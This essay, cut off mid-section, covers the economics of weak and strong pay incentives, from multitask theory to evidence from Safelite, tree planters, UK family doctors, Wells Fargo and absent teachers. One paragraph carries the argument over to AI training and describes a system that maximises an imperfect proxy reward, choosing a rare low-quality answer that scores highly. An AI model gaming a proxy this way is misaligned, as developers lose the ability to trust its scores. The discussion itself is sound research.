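# The performance cost of weak incentives and the competitive pressure against them

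## Strong and weak incentives and the work they leave unmeasured

In economics, an incentive is the part of a worker's reward that depends on results. With a strong, or high-powered, incentive, the reward changes a lot when measured results change. The simplest example is a piece rate, under which a machinist who sews twice as many shirts earns twice as much. With a weak, or low-powered, incentive, the reward changes little or not at all with measured results. The usual example is a fixed salary, which is how most employees are paid. Economists long found this hard to explain, because people respond to money, and an employer who pays the same regardless of results appears to be giving up output for nothing.

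An influential explanation for weak incentives is that strong ones draw effort towards measured output, the part of the work that a pay scheme, a benchmark or a buyer can see and count. Much of what an employer wants falls outside it. A machinist, for example, also looks after the machine and shows new recruits how to thread it. Sometimes people can't count what they want at all, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score for what a pupil has learned. Weak incentives leave room for uncounted work, but staff produce less of what the employer can count, some of them slack, and some pursue aims of their own. How large these losses are, and whether an organisation can continue to accept them while its rivals do not, are questions about factories, schools, government offices and, lately, AI developers, who must decide how hard to push a system towards a score that only approximates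 what they want.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) describes what happened when the American bank Wells Fargo put a strong incentive on a poor proxy. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to its customers and checked their figures daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. These accounts raised the count that the bank used as a proxy for new business, though there was no new business behind them. They earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more.

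### Incentives in markets and inside firms

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1985) called an incentive high-powered when a person keeps the revenue left after costs and can affect both revenue and costs through their own effort. An independent supplier has this kind of incentive, but a manager who runs the same workshop for a salary does not.

Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes the market and the firm as opposites. In the market, incentives are strong, neither side can give the other orders, and the courts settle disputes. Inside a firm, incentives are weak, but managers have strong authority and settle disputes themselves.

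It is not obvious why a firm should have to choose between strong incentives and coordination. A manufacturer could buy its supplier and promise to change almost nothing. The supplier's manager would still keep the workshop's net receipts, and the new owner would step in only where coordination brought a joint gain. The merged firm would then never do worse than the two separate firms and would sometimes do better. If the same argument held for every merger, the whole economy would end up as one company.

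Williamson answered that nobody can hold the parties to these promises. The manager no longer owns the machines, so he or she can earn more by running them hard, putting off maintenance and leaving the repairs to a successor. The owner now controls the accounts, and can shrink the manager's receipts without openly breaking the agreement by lowering the internal price at which the workshop sells to the parent or raising the depreciation charge. A manager who expects this will not work as an independent owner would. The firm therefore tends to move to a salary with periodic reviews, which removes most of the manager's reason to abuse the machines or worry about the accounts. A salary also makes the workshop easier to redirect, since the manager loses little when the orders change.

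Williamson thought the firm's weak incentives also had drawbacks. He argued that an outside supplier on a fixed price absorbs an unexpected rise in costs and works furiously to contain it, whereas a division inside the firm explains the rise and negotiates. He also expected internal politics to matter more where pay matters less. He based these arguments on how people can be expected to behave and did not estimate the size of the effects. He conceded that economists had studied the failures of bureaucracy much less than those of markets.

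### Tasks that compete for the same hours

Holmström and his co-author Paul Milgrom arrived at weak incentives by a different route, one that needs neither manipulated accounts nor specialised machines. The older theory they started from gives the worker a single task. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured output, and measured output equals effort plus luck. If a unit of effort is worth p to the employer, the best rate is

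α = p / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c″ is the speed at which extra effort becomes more burdensome. On this formula, weak pay makes sense only when luck swamps effort or when the worker badly needs a steady income. If the employer can measure output exactly, σ² is zero and the worker should receive the full value p of every unit. The trouble is that employers often pay fixed wages even where output is easy to count.

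Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, changed two assumptions. First, they assumed that a worker will willingly put in effort up to some limit and needs extra pay only for effort beyond it. A salary therefore buys a fair amount of work, and within the limit the worker has no reason to favour one task over another and will divide the time as the employer asks. Second, they gave the worker several tasks that draw on the same time and attention. Paying for one task then discourages work on the others, because the worker gives up that payment for every hour spent on them.

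Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. If nobody can measure the teaching of creative thinking, the school cannot reward it directly. But it can pay less for test scores, so that a teacher gives up less pay by spending an hour on creative thinking.

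Holmstrom and Milgrom proved the extreme case with a model of a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing without these unmeasured qualities. Under a fixed fee, the builder works as much as he is willing to and divides his effort sensibly, so the job has a positive value. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all his effort to punctuality, and the value of the job falls to zero. A penalty for punctuality doesn't help either, because he then stops caring about the schedule. The fixed fee is therefore best even if the builder does not mind risk, a result that the one-task formula could never produce.

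How widely the result applies depends on those assumptions. If the tasks help each other, as when drilling the basics makes creative thinking easier to teach, the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger. The result also assumes that workers have some goodwill, because a worker without any would make no effort for a fixed fee.

The same reasoning explains Williamson's contrast between market and firm. Suppose the unmeasured task is maintaining a machine whose value nobody can assess from month to month. If the firm owns the machine, a strong reward for output leads the worker to neglect it, so the firm pays a flat wage. A worker who owns the machine may instead put too much effort into maintaining it and too little into production, so the contract has to reward output strongly. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to fast-food chains, which ran about 30 per cent of their restaurants and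 franchised the others. A franchisee paid the chain a royalty of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant selling the same food typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also drew on research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein into electronics firms, which sold through either salaried staff or independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was the difficulty of measuring what each salesperson had sold. Training specific to the firm, which should matter under theories in Williamson's tradition, had no significant effect. These results favour an explanation based on measurement, but they don't establish which one. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered a second reading, in which firms employ sales staff because an employer can forbid them to sell other companies' goods.

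### A worked example

A numerical example shows how much depends on the unmeasured work. A worker has two tasks, one that the employer can measure and one that nobody can. The worker willingly works 8 hours a day. Working longer, for a total of t hours, imposes a burden equivalent to (t − 8)² in money, so two extra hours cost the worker 4. Each hour on the measured task produces 10. The unmeasured task has diminishing returns, with a₂ hours producing 40√a₂, which is 40 after one hour and 80 after four. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

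On a fixed salary, the worker works 8 hours and splits them between the two tasks as the employer asks. The best split is 4 and 4, because one more hour on either task would then add about the same amount. The measured task yields 40 and the unmeasured one 80, for a total of 120.

Now the employer adds a bonus of 4 for each measured hour. The worker stays until the effort of another hour would outweigh the bonus, which happens at 10 hours, and spends all of them on the measured task because an hour on the other task earns no bonus. Measured output rises to 100, and subtracting the 4 in extra effort leaves a total of 96. The bonus payments, 40 in all, pass from employer to worker and don't change the total. For comparison, the table also shows a bonus equal to the full value of the measured hour and an ideal case in which the employer could observe and direct every hour.

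| Arrangement | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Measured output | Unmeasured value | Cost of extra effort | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| Bonus of 4 an hour | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Bonus of 10 an hour | 13 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 25 | 105 |
| Every hour directed | 9 | 4 | 90 | 80 | 25 | 145 |

Measured output is 60 per cent lower under the salary than under the bonus of 4, but the salary creates more value. Even the bonus of 10, which the one-task formula gives for a worker with no risk to bear, creates less value than the salary. The salary still falls well short of the ideal, by 25, because it cannot get the worker to stay beyond the eighth hour.

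The harm from the bonus comes from the switch between tasks rather than the size of the reward, at least for a worker who has no preference between the tasks. Even a bonus of a hundredth would move all eight hours to the measured task and cut the total from 120 to about 80. Larger bonuses recover some of that loss by lengthening the day. A teacher who cares about creative thinking would switch less abruptly, so a small bonus would do less harm.

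The ranking can reverse if the weight of the unmeasured task, w, is lower than the 40 used so far. If the employer always chooses the best split, the salary yields 80 + w²/40, which falls to 96 when w is about 25.3. The bonus of 4 beats the salary below that weight, and the bonus of 10 beats it below about 31.6. The ranking could never reverse in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder, because they assumed that the job was worthless without the unmeasured part. Most jobs are probably less extreme. To know whether a salary is better than a bonus, an employer then has to estimate the value of something nobody measures to within about a third. Managers can honestly disagree about this, especially if one sees only idle staff and another sees only neglected work.

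The comparison so far assumes that salaried staff work in good faith. Suppose instead that they spend some of their 8 hours on aims of their own that are worth nothing to anyone else, and that they drop these as soon as a measured hour pays 4. Any private pleasure they take in these aims is left out of the sum. Each hour taken from the measured task lowers the salary scheme's total by 10, so its lead of 24 over the bonus of 4 is gone after 2.4 hours. If the time comes from the unmeasured task, the lead is gone after about 2 hours. An hour and a half taken from the measured task is enough to erase the salary scheme's lead over the bonus of 10.

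An employer can use rules instead of money to limit the hours staff spend on private activities. Holmström and Milgrom observed that a ban on personal telephone calls is much easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of the working day, and they analysed employers who can only permit a private activity or forbid it. Such an employer should permit an activity only if the time staff would spend on it, at their current rate of pay, is worth more there than in the employer's own task. When the reward for the main task is weak, staff spend longer on private activities, so fewer of these are worth permitting. A salesperson on commission can therefore be given more freedom than a salaried clerk, who has fixed hours and a list of prohibitions. On this view, much of the rigidity of bureaucracies results from weak pay incentives, which are adopted because performance is hard to measure. Holmström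 grants that people detest such rules because they discourage initiative, so a full account of the drawbacks of a salary would have to include them.

Another remedy is to separate the tasks. If one person does the measurable work and another does the rest, the employer can give the first strong incentives and the second weak ones without drawing effort away from either task. Holmström mentions a proposal to do this in schools, where some teachers would specialise in the softer skills and not be responsible for test results. Separation helps only where the work can be divided. The machinist, for example, cannot easily leave the care of the machine to someone else while using it.

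### Limited pressure on a proxy in AI

AI developers face a related choice when they train a system to score well on a proxy, such as a numerical reward meant to reflect human judgements of its answers. Mild optimisation means deliberately stopping short of the highest attainable proxy score. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system that is asked to paint one car pink, paints one car and stops. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a small calculation. A system has three possible answers to a question, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and before training it gives them 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so gentle training, such as training that penalises departures from the system's earlier behaviour (a KL penalty),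 shifts the system mainly from the second answer to the first, and quality improves. Maximising the proxy score selects the rare third answer, and quality drops from an average of 0.74 to 0.4. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a more general theorem, called "Goldilocks' law", which states that with a suitably chosen but imperfect proxy, a sufficiently restrained system can improve on present performance, while a sufficiently capable maximiser does catastrophic harm. In practice it is difficult to find the stopping point, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate it in advance. The system is only partly like the worker, because it isn't dividing hours between tasks. Wells Fargo is a closer parallel, because real business and sham accounts both raised the same count.

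In both settings, three quantities are easily confused, though they can move in opposite directions. Measured output is what the incentive scheme counts. Total value is everything the work produces, counted or not, less the burden of extra effort. Competitive position is how an organisation stands against its rivals for customers, staff and investment. In the worked example, a firm that pays salaries has a measured output of 40, against 100 for a rival that pays the bonus of 4, but a total value of 120 against 96. Its competitive position depends on what outsiders can observe. Buyers who see only the measured output will think the rival is two and a half times as productive and send it their orders, so the salaried firm may shrink even though its work is more valuable. If customers notice soon enough that the rival neglects half of the job, and tell each other, the orders will go to the salaried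 firm instead.

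## How much output falls when pay does not depend on it

Output can fall for two reasons when pay does not depend on it. Existing workers may do less because extra effort earns them nothing. The most productive people may also leave or never apply, because they can earn more from an employer that pays by results. Following the same workers through a change of pay measures only the first loss. Measuring both requires comparing the output of the whole workforce before and after the change.

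### The same workers and different workers

The best-known measurements come from Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved its installers from an hourly wage to a piece rate of about $20 a window, and guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone whose piece-rate earnings for the week fell below that. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analysed the company's records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because Safelite made the change in stages, most installers worked under both kinds of pay, and Lazear could compare each one's output under the two.

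Employers who pay an hourly wage still set a minimum output and dismiss people who keep falling below it. Lazear points out that if all workers were alike, the employer could set this minimum at the efficient level and lose nothing by paying a flat wage. But workers differ, so any single minimum is too high for the slowest and too low for the fastest, who gain nothing by exceeding it. A piece rate with guaranteed minimum pay leaves the slowest roughly where they were and gives the fastest a reason to do more. Lazear therefore expected a switch to this scheme to raise average output, widen the differences in output between workers, and attract and keep abler people.

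Installers fitted an average of 2.69 windows in an eight-hour day under the hourly wage and 3.23 under the piece rate, which is 20 per cent more. This comparison is unreliable because demand for car glass varies with the weather and Safelite's new managers had changed other things too. When Lazear allowed for the month and the year, the gain was 36 per cent, which includes the effect of changes in who worked there. When he also compared each installer only with that installer's own record, the gain was 20 per cent, which is the extra output from the same people. The 1996 paper therefore gives a range of 20 to 36 per cent.

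Lazear (2000), in the journal version of *Performance Pay and Productivity*, put the gain at 44 per cent, about half of it from the same people producing more. The working paper's figure of 36 per cent was probably lower because Lazear had read differences in logarithms directly as percentages. A logarithmic difference of 0.36 is a rise of about 43 per cent, and one of 0.20, the estimate for a given installer, is a rise of about 22 per cent. By these estimates, output under the hourly wage was about 30 per cent lower than under performance pay for the workforce as a whole, and about 18 per cent lower for a given installer.

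The half of the gain that did not come from the same people working harder is less certain. Some of it reflects who stayed, since turnover rose after the change except among the most productive installers. Average paid sick leave fell by almost 60 per cent, nearly all of it because people who took little sick leave replaced people who took a lot. Installers who joined after the change fitted 3.00 windows a day, against 3.17 for longer-serving colleagues on the same piece rate, a small gap given how quickly installers improved with experience. But Lazear acknowledges that some of the 36 per cent reflects the order in which Safelite moved its staff to the piece rate. If better installers switched first, for example, some of the apparent effect of the piece rate would be due to their ability.

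Safelite shared the gain with its staff. A given installer's pay rose by 9.6 per cent, about half as much as their output, and the average labour cost per window fell from about $44 to $35. The company also penalised careless work. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon afterwards, and the company could tell who had fitted it. That installer had to pay for the replacement glass and fit it unpaid before taking on any paid job. Lazear also describes an arrangement in which the company gave the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen worker at the same shop. Everyone there knew who was at fault, and they pressed careless colleagues to improve or resign. He reports no defect rates from before and after the change, so it isn't certain how well these penalties worked.

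Because Safelite decided whom to move and when, its records cannot fully separate the effect of pay from the effect of those decisions. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, avoided this problem by assigning pay at random. He worked with a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that normally paid by the tree, and picked nine of its planters at random. He chose three blocks of land, each with uniform ground, and divided each into one part for piece rates and one for fixed wages. Each man who planted on a block worked equal numbers of days there under each kind of pay. The planters did not know about the experiment, and the firm explained the fixed wages by telling them that it had failed to agree a price per tree for some of the land.

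Over 120 planter-days, the men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day on the piece rate and 1,037, or 17 per cent fewer, on the fixed wage. This is close to the 18 per cent difference for a given installer at Safelite. Shearer expresses the result as a gain of about 20 per cent from the piece rate, ranging from 8 per cent on one block to 31 per cent on another. The firm checked the planting and found no difference in quality. The sample was small, with only nine men, all of whom had chosen to work for a firm that pays by the tree. The experiment also does not capture any loss from productive planters quitting, since nobody expected the fixed wage to last.

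When output falls, an employer's cost per unit need not rise in proportion, because people will usually accept less pay for working less hard. During the experiment, the firm paid planters $217 a day on the fixed wage, almost as much as the $231 they earned on the piece rate, so each tree cost 21.4 cents instead of 18.6. Shearer then used a model of the planters' behaviour to estimate that if the firm switched to fixed wages permanently and paid just enough to obtain the effort he had observed, each tree would cost only 2.7 per cent more than under the piece rate. An employer that can easily hire more planters may therefore lose much less than the fall in output suggests.

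Very short comparisons may also slightly overstate the benefit of piece rates. Paarsch and Shearer (1996), in *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity*, found that output fell by 3 to 5 per cent among planters on piece rates as they worked more days in a row, but did not fall among planters on fixed wages.

### When a strong incentive ends

Unlike windows and trees, a doctor's work can be counted only in part. The best evidence on it comes from a payment scheme that has since ended. Most family doctors in the United Kingdom work in small practices that they own, treating patients under contract to the National Health Service. In 2004 the health service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid practices according to the share of their patients who received certain kinds of care or met certain targets, such as a blood pressure below a set level. At first it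 provided 20 to 25 per cent of a practice's income.

In 2014 the English scheme stopped paying for many of these indicators. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, examined 12 of them, together with six that still earned payments, in the electronic records of 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients. They compared performance after the change with the trend before it. Performance on all 12 fell within a year, while performance on the other six hardly changed. The largest fall, of 62.3 percentage points, was in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points.

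Doctors may give advice without recording it, so nobody knows how much of the 62-point fall in recorded advice was lost care. But laboratory tests update the record automatically, so the fall in recorded thyroid tests means that fewer patients had one. Minchin and colleagues conclude that doctors did change some of the care they gave.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 but continued to collect some of the data, while England kept its scheme. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators for three years before and three years after the change, starting with 979 Scottish practices and 7,921 English ones. Relative to England, 12 of the indicators had fallen in Scotland after one year and 10 after three.

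The size of the fall again depended on how care is recorded. After three years, the share of patients with serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan was 40.2 points lower than the English comparison implied. Doctors claim this indicator by ticking a box and give no evidence of what the plan contains. Blood pressure control was 10 to 19 points lower, depending on the illness, but the scheme does not count readings that doctors note in free text. Prescriptions and laboratory tests are almost always recorded electronically. Blood sugar control fell by 2 to 5 points, and neither flu vaccination nor the use of drugs to prevent clotting in heart patients showed a statistically significant fall. Morales and colleagues conclude that the real loss of care was probably small.

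*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combines these two studies with earlier ones, many of which examined the introduction of the payments. The table gives the median change, in percentage points, from the level expected from the earlier trend.

| Kind of care | 1 year after payments began | 3 years after payments began | 1 year after payments ended | 3 years after payments ended |
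|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex tasks, such as foot screening in diabetes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

By the third year the payments had added almost nothing to the trend, yet ending them lowered recorded care by almost 13 points. This is partly because the two halves of the table cover different indicators. For the 14 groups of indicators with data on both changes, the median gain at three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9. Care was also improving before 2004 for other reasons. That improvement may have slowed without the payments, in which case the comparison understates their effect. Ho and colleagues also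 suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain standards. If so, withdrawing a strong incentive does more harm than never having had one, and these falls overstate how much weak incentives reduce performance in a service that has always used them.

Before the Scottish results appeared, *The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (2017) predicted that standards would probably not drop much without the scheme, because the activities it rewarded had become routine. This prediction was nearly right for what doctors prescribed but wrong for what they recorded. The scheme's effects on health are unclear. Ho and colleagues cite one study that found a fall after 2004, for the conditions in the scheme, in emergency and other hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent. They cite another that found deaths from those conditions fell no faster than in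 comparable countries.

Wells Fargo's figures are even harder to interpret as lost work. The bank ended sales goals for its branch staff in October 2016, a few weeks after regulators fined it over the sham accounts. It reported that customers opened 44 per cent fewer personal current accounts that month than a year earlier and made half as many credit-card applications. Some of the missing accounts would have been shams, and others would have been accepted under pressure and never used. Publicity about the scandal must also have put off many people who would otherwise have become customers, so the monthly totals cannot show how much honest selling stopped because staff no longer had targets.

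### More output of lower quality

With strong incentives, workers may also produce more units by lowering the quality of each. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories that offered a bonus for quantity and also tracked quality. Workers produced more, and the quality of their work fell. The effect was much stronger among workers whose basic pay was a flat wage than among those who already earned a piece rate. This is a milder form of the switch between tasks in the two-task example, since workers did not give up on quality altogether.

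Inspection can limit the harm to quality from piece rates, but it also reduces the gain. For *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack (2017) hired casual day labourers in rural Malawi at piece rates set partly at random. Higher rates raised output because people worked harder, not because better workers took the job. Guiteras and Jack also randomly varied how strictly they checked the quality of the work, and stricter checks improved quality but reduced quantity. So a piece rate with good inspection is likely to raise output by less than a piece rate alone, and the employer also has to pay for the inspectors. The tree-planting firm in Shearer's experiment had about one monitor for every ten planters. Safelite had an advantage because it had already installed its computer system to manage stock and reduce delays.

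Doctors' work was harder to inspect, and some doctors appear to have focused on what the scheme measured. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the blood pressure readings that counted for payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and tended to be exactly at the target. They also report that, three years after the payments began, 19 kinds of care that the scheme never paid for were a median of 1.9 points below their earlier trend. Patients also reported slightly less continuity of care, meaning that they saw the same doctor less often. These losses in work that the scheme did not count are small, but they should be weighed against the 6.1 points that the payments added in their first year.

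### Fixed pay with a threat of dismissal

Planters on the fixed wage still planted 83 per cent as many trees as on the piece rate. Goodwill may explain this, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, but so may the wish to keep the job. Ritter and Taylor (2004), in *Low-Powered Incentives and the Motivation of Critical Workers*, show how much effort that wish alone can produce. They assume that workers have no goodwill and that contracts cannot specify performance, because managers' impressions of it are private and imperfect. The employer pays a fixed wage and dismisses anyone whose work seems to fall below a threshold.

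If each unit of performance costs the worker one unit of money, the worker keeps improving until

β × f × (V − Vᵃ) = 1.

Here f is the amount by which one more unit of performance lowers the chance of dismissal, V is the value of having the job, Vᵃ is the value of the worker's best alternative, and β, slightly below one, discounts the future. When an extra unit of performance cuts the chance of dismissal by one percentage point, the worker will supply it only if the job is worth a little over 100 units more than the best alternative. The employer therefore has to pay more than the worker could get elsewhere.

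Ritter and Taylor prove that when all workers are alike, the employer's best policy produces the same performance as if it could observe and reward work perfectly, so output does not fall. But the employer has to pay a wage premium proportional to the errors in managers' impressions. The premium goes to the workers, so it is not an overall loss, but it is still a cost to a firm that has to compete with others.

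Fixed pay looks better still where one poor performance can ruin the whole product. Ritter and Taylor give the example of an orchestra, where a second violinist who plays out of tune spoils the symphony. They compare a fixed wage with a contest between two workers for a prize, and they let the difficulty of the work vary, since anyone can be ill or face an unusual problem. A larger prize makes the worker who is having a good day try harder. The one having a bad day is less likely to win and may give up, which in an orchestra could spoil the whole performance. In one of their simulations, a worker having a bad day performed better under a fixed wage with the threat of dismissal than under a contest with a prize of any size. They also find that employers in this position should pay more and dismiss fewer people, which fits how orchestras treat their players. However, in their model a small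 prize on top of the fixed wage always raises profit.

All this depends on the threat of dismissal. The worker has no reason to make an effort if the job is worth no more than the alternatives, so that V − Vᵃ is zero, or if the employer cannot or never does dismiss people. If managers have little idea who is working well, because they supervise too many people or work in another building, fixed pay can still motivate staff but becomes very expensive. Ritter and Taylor's argument is also theoretical, and they did not test it on data from orchestras or any other employer.

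### Countable work and traceable faults

The estimates for Safelite and the tree planters agree closely, but the two jobs are very similar. In both, the employer can count what each person produces, no one else's work affects the count, and inspectors can trace bad work to the person who did it. Lazear considered Safelite an especially strong case for piece rates and doubted that they would work as well in managerial and professional jobs. The two firms are also not a random sample of employers. Safelite kept its piece rate because it was profitable, and the tree-planting firm used fixed wages on fewer than 1 per cent of planting days. Firms that pay salaries may do so because they would gain less from a piece rate or lose too much in quality.

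A fall of 17 or 18 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate for a given worker when the count captures almost everything of value. It does not carry over to other jobs, and measured output can fall further. In the two-task example it fell by 60 per cent under the salary, even though the worker produced more in total. The studies of family doctors come closest to testing a job in which much of the work goes uncounted. Scotland abolished the scheme partly to give doctors back the time they spent filling in the records, but nobody could put a value on that time, and Morales and colleagues had no data on how the doctors used it.

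## Shirking and drift in public bureaucracies

British family doctors were unusual among people who serve the public in how much of their income depended on measured results. A schoolteacher, a tax inspector or a diplomat usually earns a salary based on grade and length of service, and is rarely fired for doing the job badly. Such employees can shirk, which means putting in less effort than they agreed to, for example by staying at home on a working day. They can also drift, which means using their freedom to pursue aims other than those of the people who fund them, and they may work long hours while doing so. In the two-task example, about two and a half hours of drift a day was enough to cancel a salary's advantage over a small bonus.

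The evidence on shirking is much better than the evidence on drift, probably because a visitor can check whether a teacher is in the classroom but cannot tell whose aims a busy official is serving.

### Why governments rarely pay by results

Much public work mixes countable and uncountable tasks, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. A police force can count arrests, but not the quarrels an officer calmed before they became crimes. Some agencies can't measure even their main result. Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée (2013), in *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats*, quote the economist Jean Tirole's question of who could put reliable numbers on the US State Department's success in promoting the country's long-range security. The country also has no other such department to compare it with.

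Public bodies often answer to several authorities with different goals. Suppose one committee wants a forestry service to produce timber and another wants it to protect wildlife. If the first committee rewards timber production, staff spend less time on wildlife, so the second has a reason to penalise logging. The two schemes partly cancel out, leaving the service with weak incentives even though both committees wanted strong ones. Economists including David Martimort and Avinash Dixit have developed this argument.

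There are also two political reasons for weak incentives. Governments change their goals in ways that nobody can anticipate in a contract, so a promise to pay for results over many years is hard to believe. And a minister who could raise or cut officials' pay at will could use that power to make them serve a political party. Some weak incentives in government are therefore deliberate, and a state may even run a service itself to keep incentives weak.

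Colombia's army is an extreme example of what can happen when a government ignores these difficulties. Scarelli's *Bureaucracy and Development*, a set of Oxford lecture slides from 2026, describes research by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on the rewards that Álvaro Uribe's government offered for capturing or killing guerrillas after he won the presidency in 2002. Soldiers did not need approval before an operation and could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards. Some murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas, in what became known as "false positives". As with Wells Fargo's sham accounts, the count rose without the results it was meant to measure. The government ended the rewards in 2008, after an outcry over the abduction and murder of 22 men. Acemoglu and colleagues blame the combination of strong rewards and weak local courts, which made it easier to pass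 off a murder as a success.

### Absent teachers and nurses

Official attendance registers are an unreliable measure of shirking because the people who keep them may be covering for colleagues or themselves. Chaudhury, Hammer and colleagues (2006), in *Missing in Action*, therefore sent observers unannounced to schools and clinics in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda. On average, 19 per cent of primary teachers and 35 per cent of health workers were absent. Some had official duties elsewhere, but too few to explain such high rates. Teachers also faced little threat of dismissal. Among the heads of nearly 3,000 government schools in India, only one reported ever dismissing a teacher for repeated absence.

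These figures measure absence but do not identify its cause. The staff had both weak pay incentives and weak supervision, and either could have caused the absences. Telling the two apart requires changing the pay or the supervision and seeing whether absence changes.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, studied Seva Mandir, a charity that runs single-teacher schools in villages in Rajasthan, India. Its teachers earned 1,000 rupees a month regardless of attendance. Seva Mandir scolded those who were often away and warned that it might dismiss them. Even so, when observers made surprise visits in August 2003, 44 per cent of the teachers were absent.

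Seva Mandir then gave cameras to the teachers at 57 randomly selected schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten counted days and another 50 for each counted day beyond that. Teachers at 56 other schools stayed on the flat salary.

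In surprise visits over the next 30 months, 21 per cent of the teachers with cameras were absent, against 42 per cent of the others. Because Seva Mandir chose the schools at random, the cameras and the new pay together almost certainly caused the difference. Teachers under the old arrangement taught about 27 per cent fewer days, a larger loss than the 17 per cent that Shearer measured among tree planters on a fixed wage. Average pay was about 1,000 rupees in both groups, so each day of teaching cost Seva Mandir about 78 rupees under the flat salary and 58 under the new scheme, before the cost of the cameras.

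A quirk of the pay scheme helps show whether the teachers responded to the pay or to the cameras. A teacher who had attended only five days by late in the month could no longer get past ten, and would earn the same 500 rupees whether or not he came in again that month. On the first day of the next month, attendance began to count again. The cameras worked the same way in both months, so only the financial incentive changed. Among teachers who had not passed ten days, attendance rose by 12 to 19 percentage points from the last day of one month to the first day of the next, while it did not change among those who had.

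Fear of dismissal is unlikely to explain the monthly pattern, because Seva Mandir judged teachers on their record over a year or more and dismissed nobody during the study. Duflo and colleagues also built a model of the teachers' daily decisions, using records from the camera schools alone. With the bonus set to zero, one of their preferred versions predicted 12.9 days of work a month, which matches what the teachers on flat pay worked. Monitoring without the bonus therefore seems to have added little, although some simpler versions of the model predicted the flat-pay group's attendance badly.

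Observers found no sign that the attendance bonus led teachers to turn up and do nothing. When a school was open, its teacher was as likely to be teaching in the camera group as in the comparison group. After a year, pupils at the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, and 26 per cent of them eventually moved on to government schools, against 16 per cent of the others. The teachers said that they followed a routine and did little preparation, so there was probably little unrewarded work for the bonus to displace. That makes this a favourable case for strong incentives.

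Seva Mandir's teachers worked for a charity on contracts renewed each year. Government employees are better placed to resist such a scheme, but the government of Rajasthan tried a similar one on its own nurses, about 44 per cent of whom were absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluates the scheme, and Duflo and colleagues summarise the result. Nurses had to record their attendance with time and date stamps. Those absent half the time would lose half their pay, and persistent absentees would lose their jobs.

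In the first few months, when the government carried out these punishments, absence fell by about half. Then the government began to excuse large numbers of absences, perhaps because an official who docks a nurse's pay gets into a dispute and receives no reward. The nurses kept stamping their records, but their absence rate soon rose to that of the comparison group. Someone who read only the rules would have thought these nurses had a strong incentive to come to work.

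Both cases suggest that closer monitoring does little if workers face no consequences for being absent. They are weaker evidence about fixed salaries backed by a real threat of dismissal, as in Ritter and Taylor's theory, because the teachers on flat pay had no reason to fear dismissal, and neither did the nurses once the exemptions began. Their absence is evidence against salaries that people keep whatever they do, and a government might reduce absence by enforcing attendance without paying for results.

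### Tax collectors with a share of the revenue

In Punjab, Pakistan, the government itself kept a strong incentive in place for two years. Property tax there offers many opportunities for corruption. Collectors decide how to classify each building, and a rented house is taxed ten times as much as an owner-occupied one. For a bribe, a collector can record the lower-tax category or leave the building off the register.

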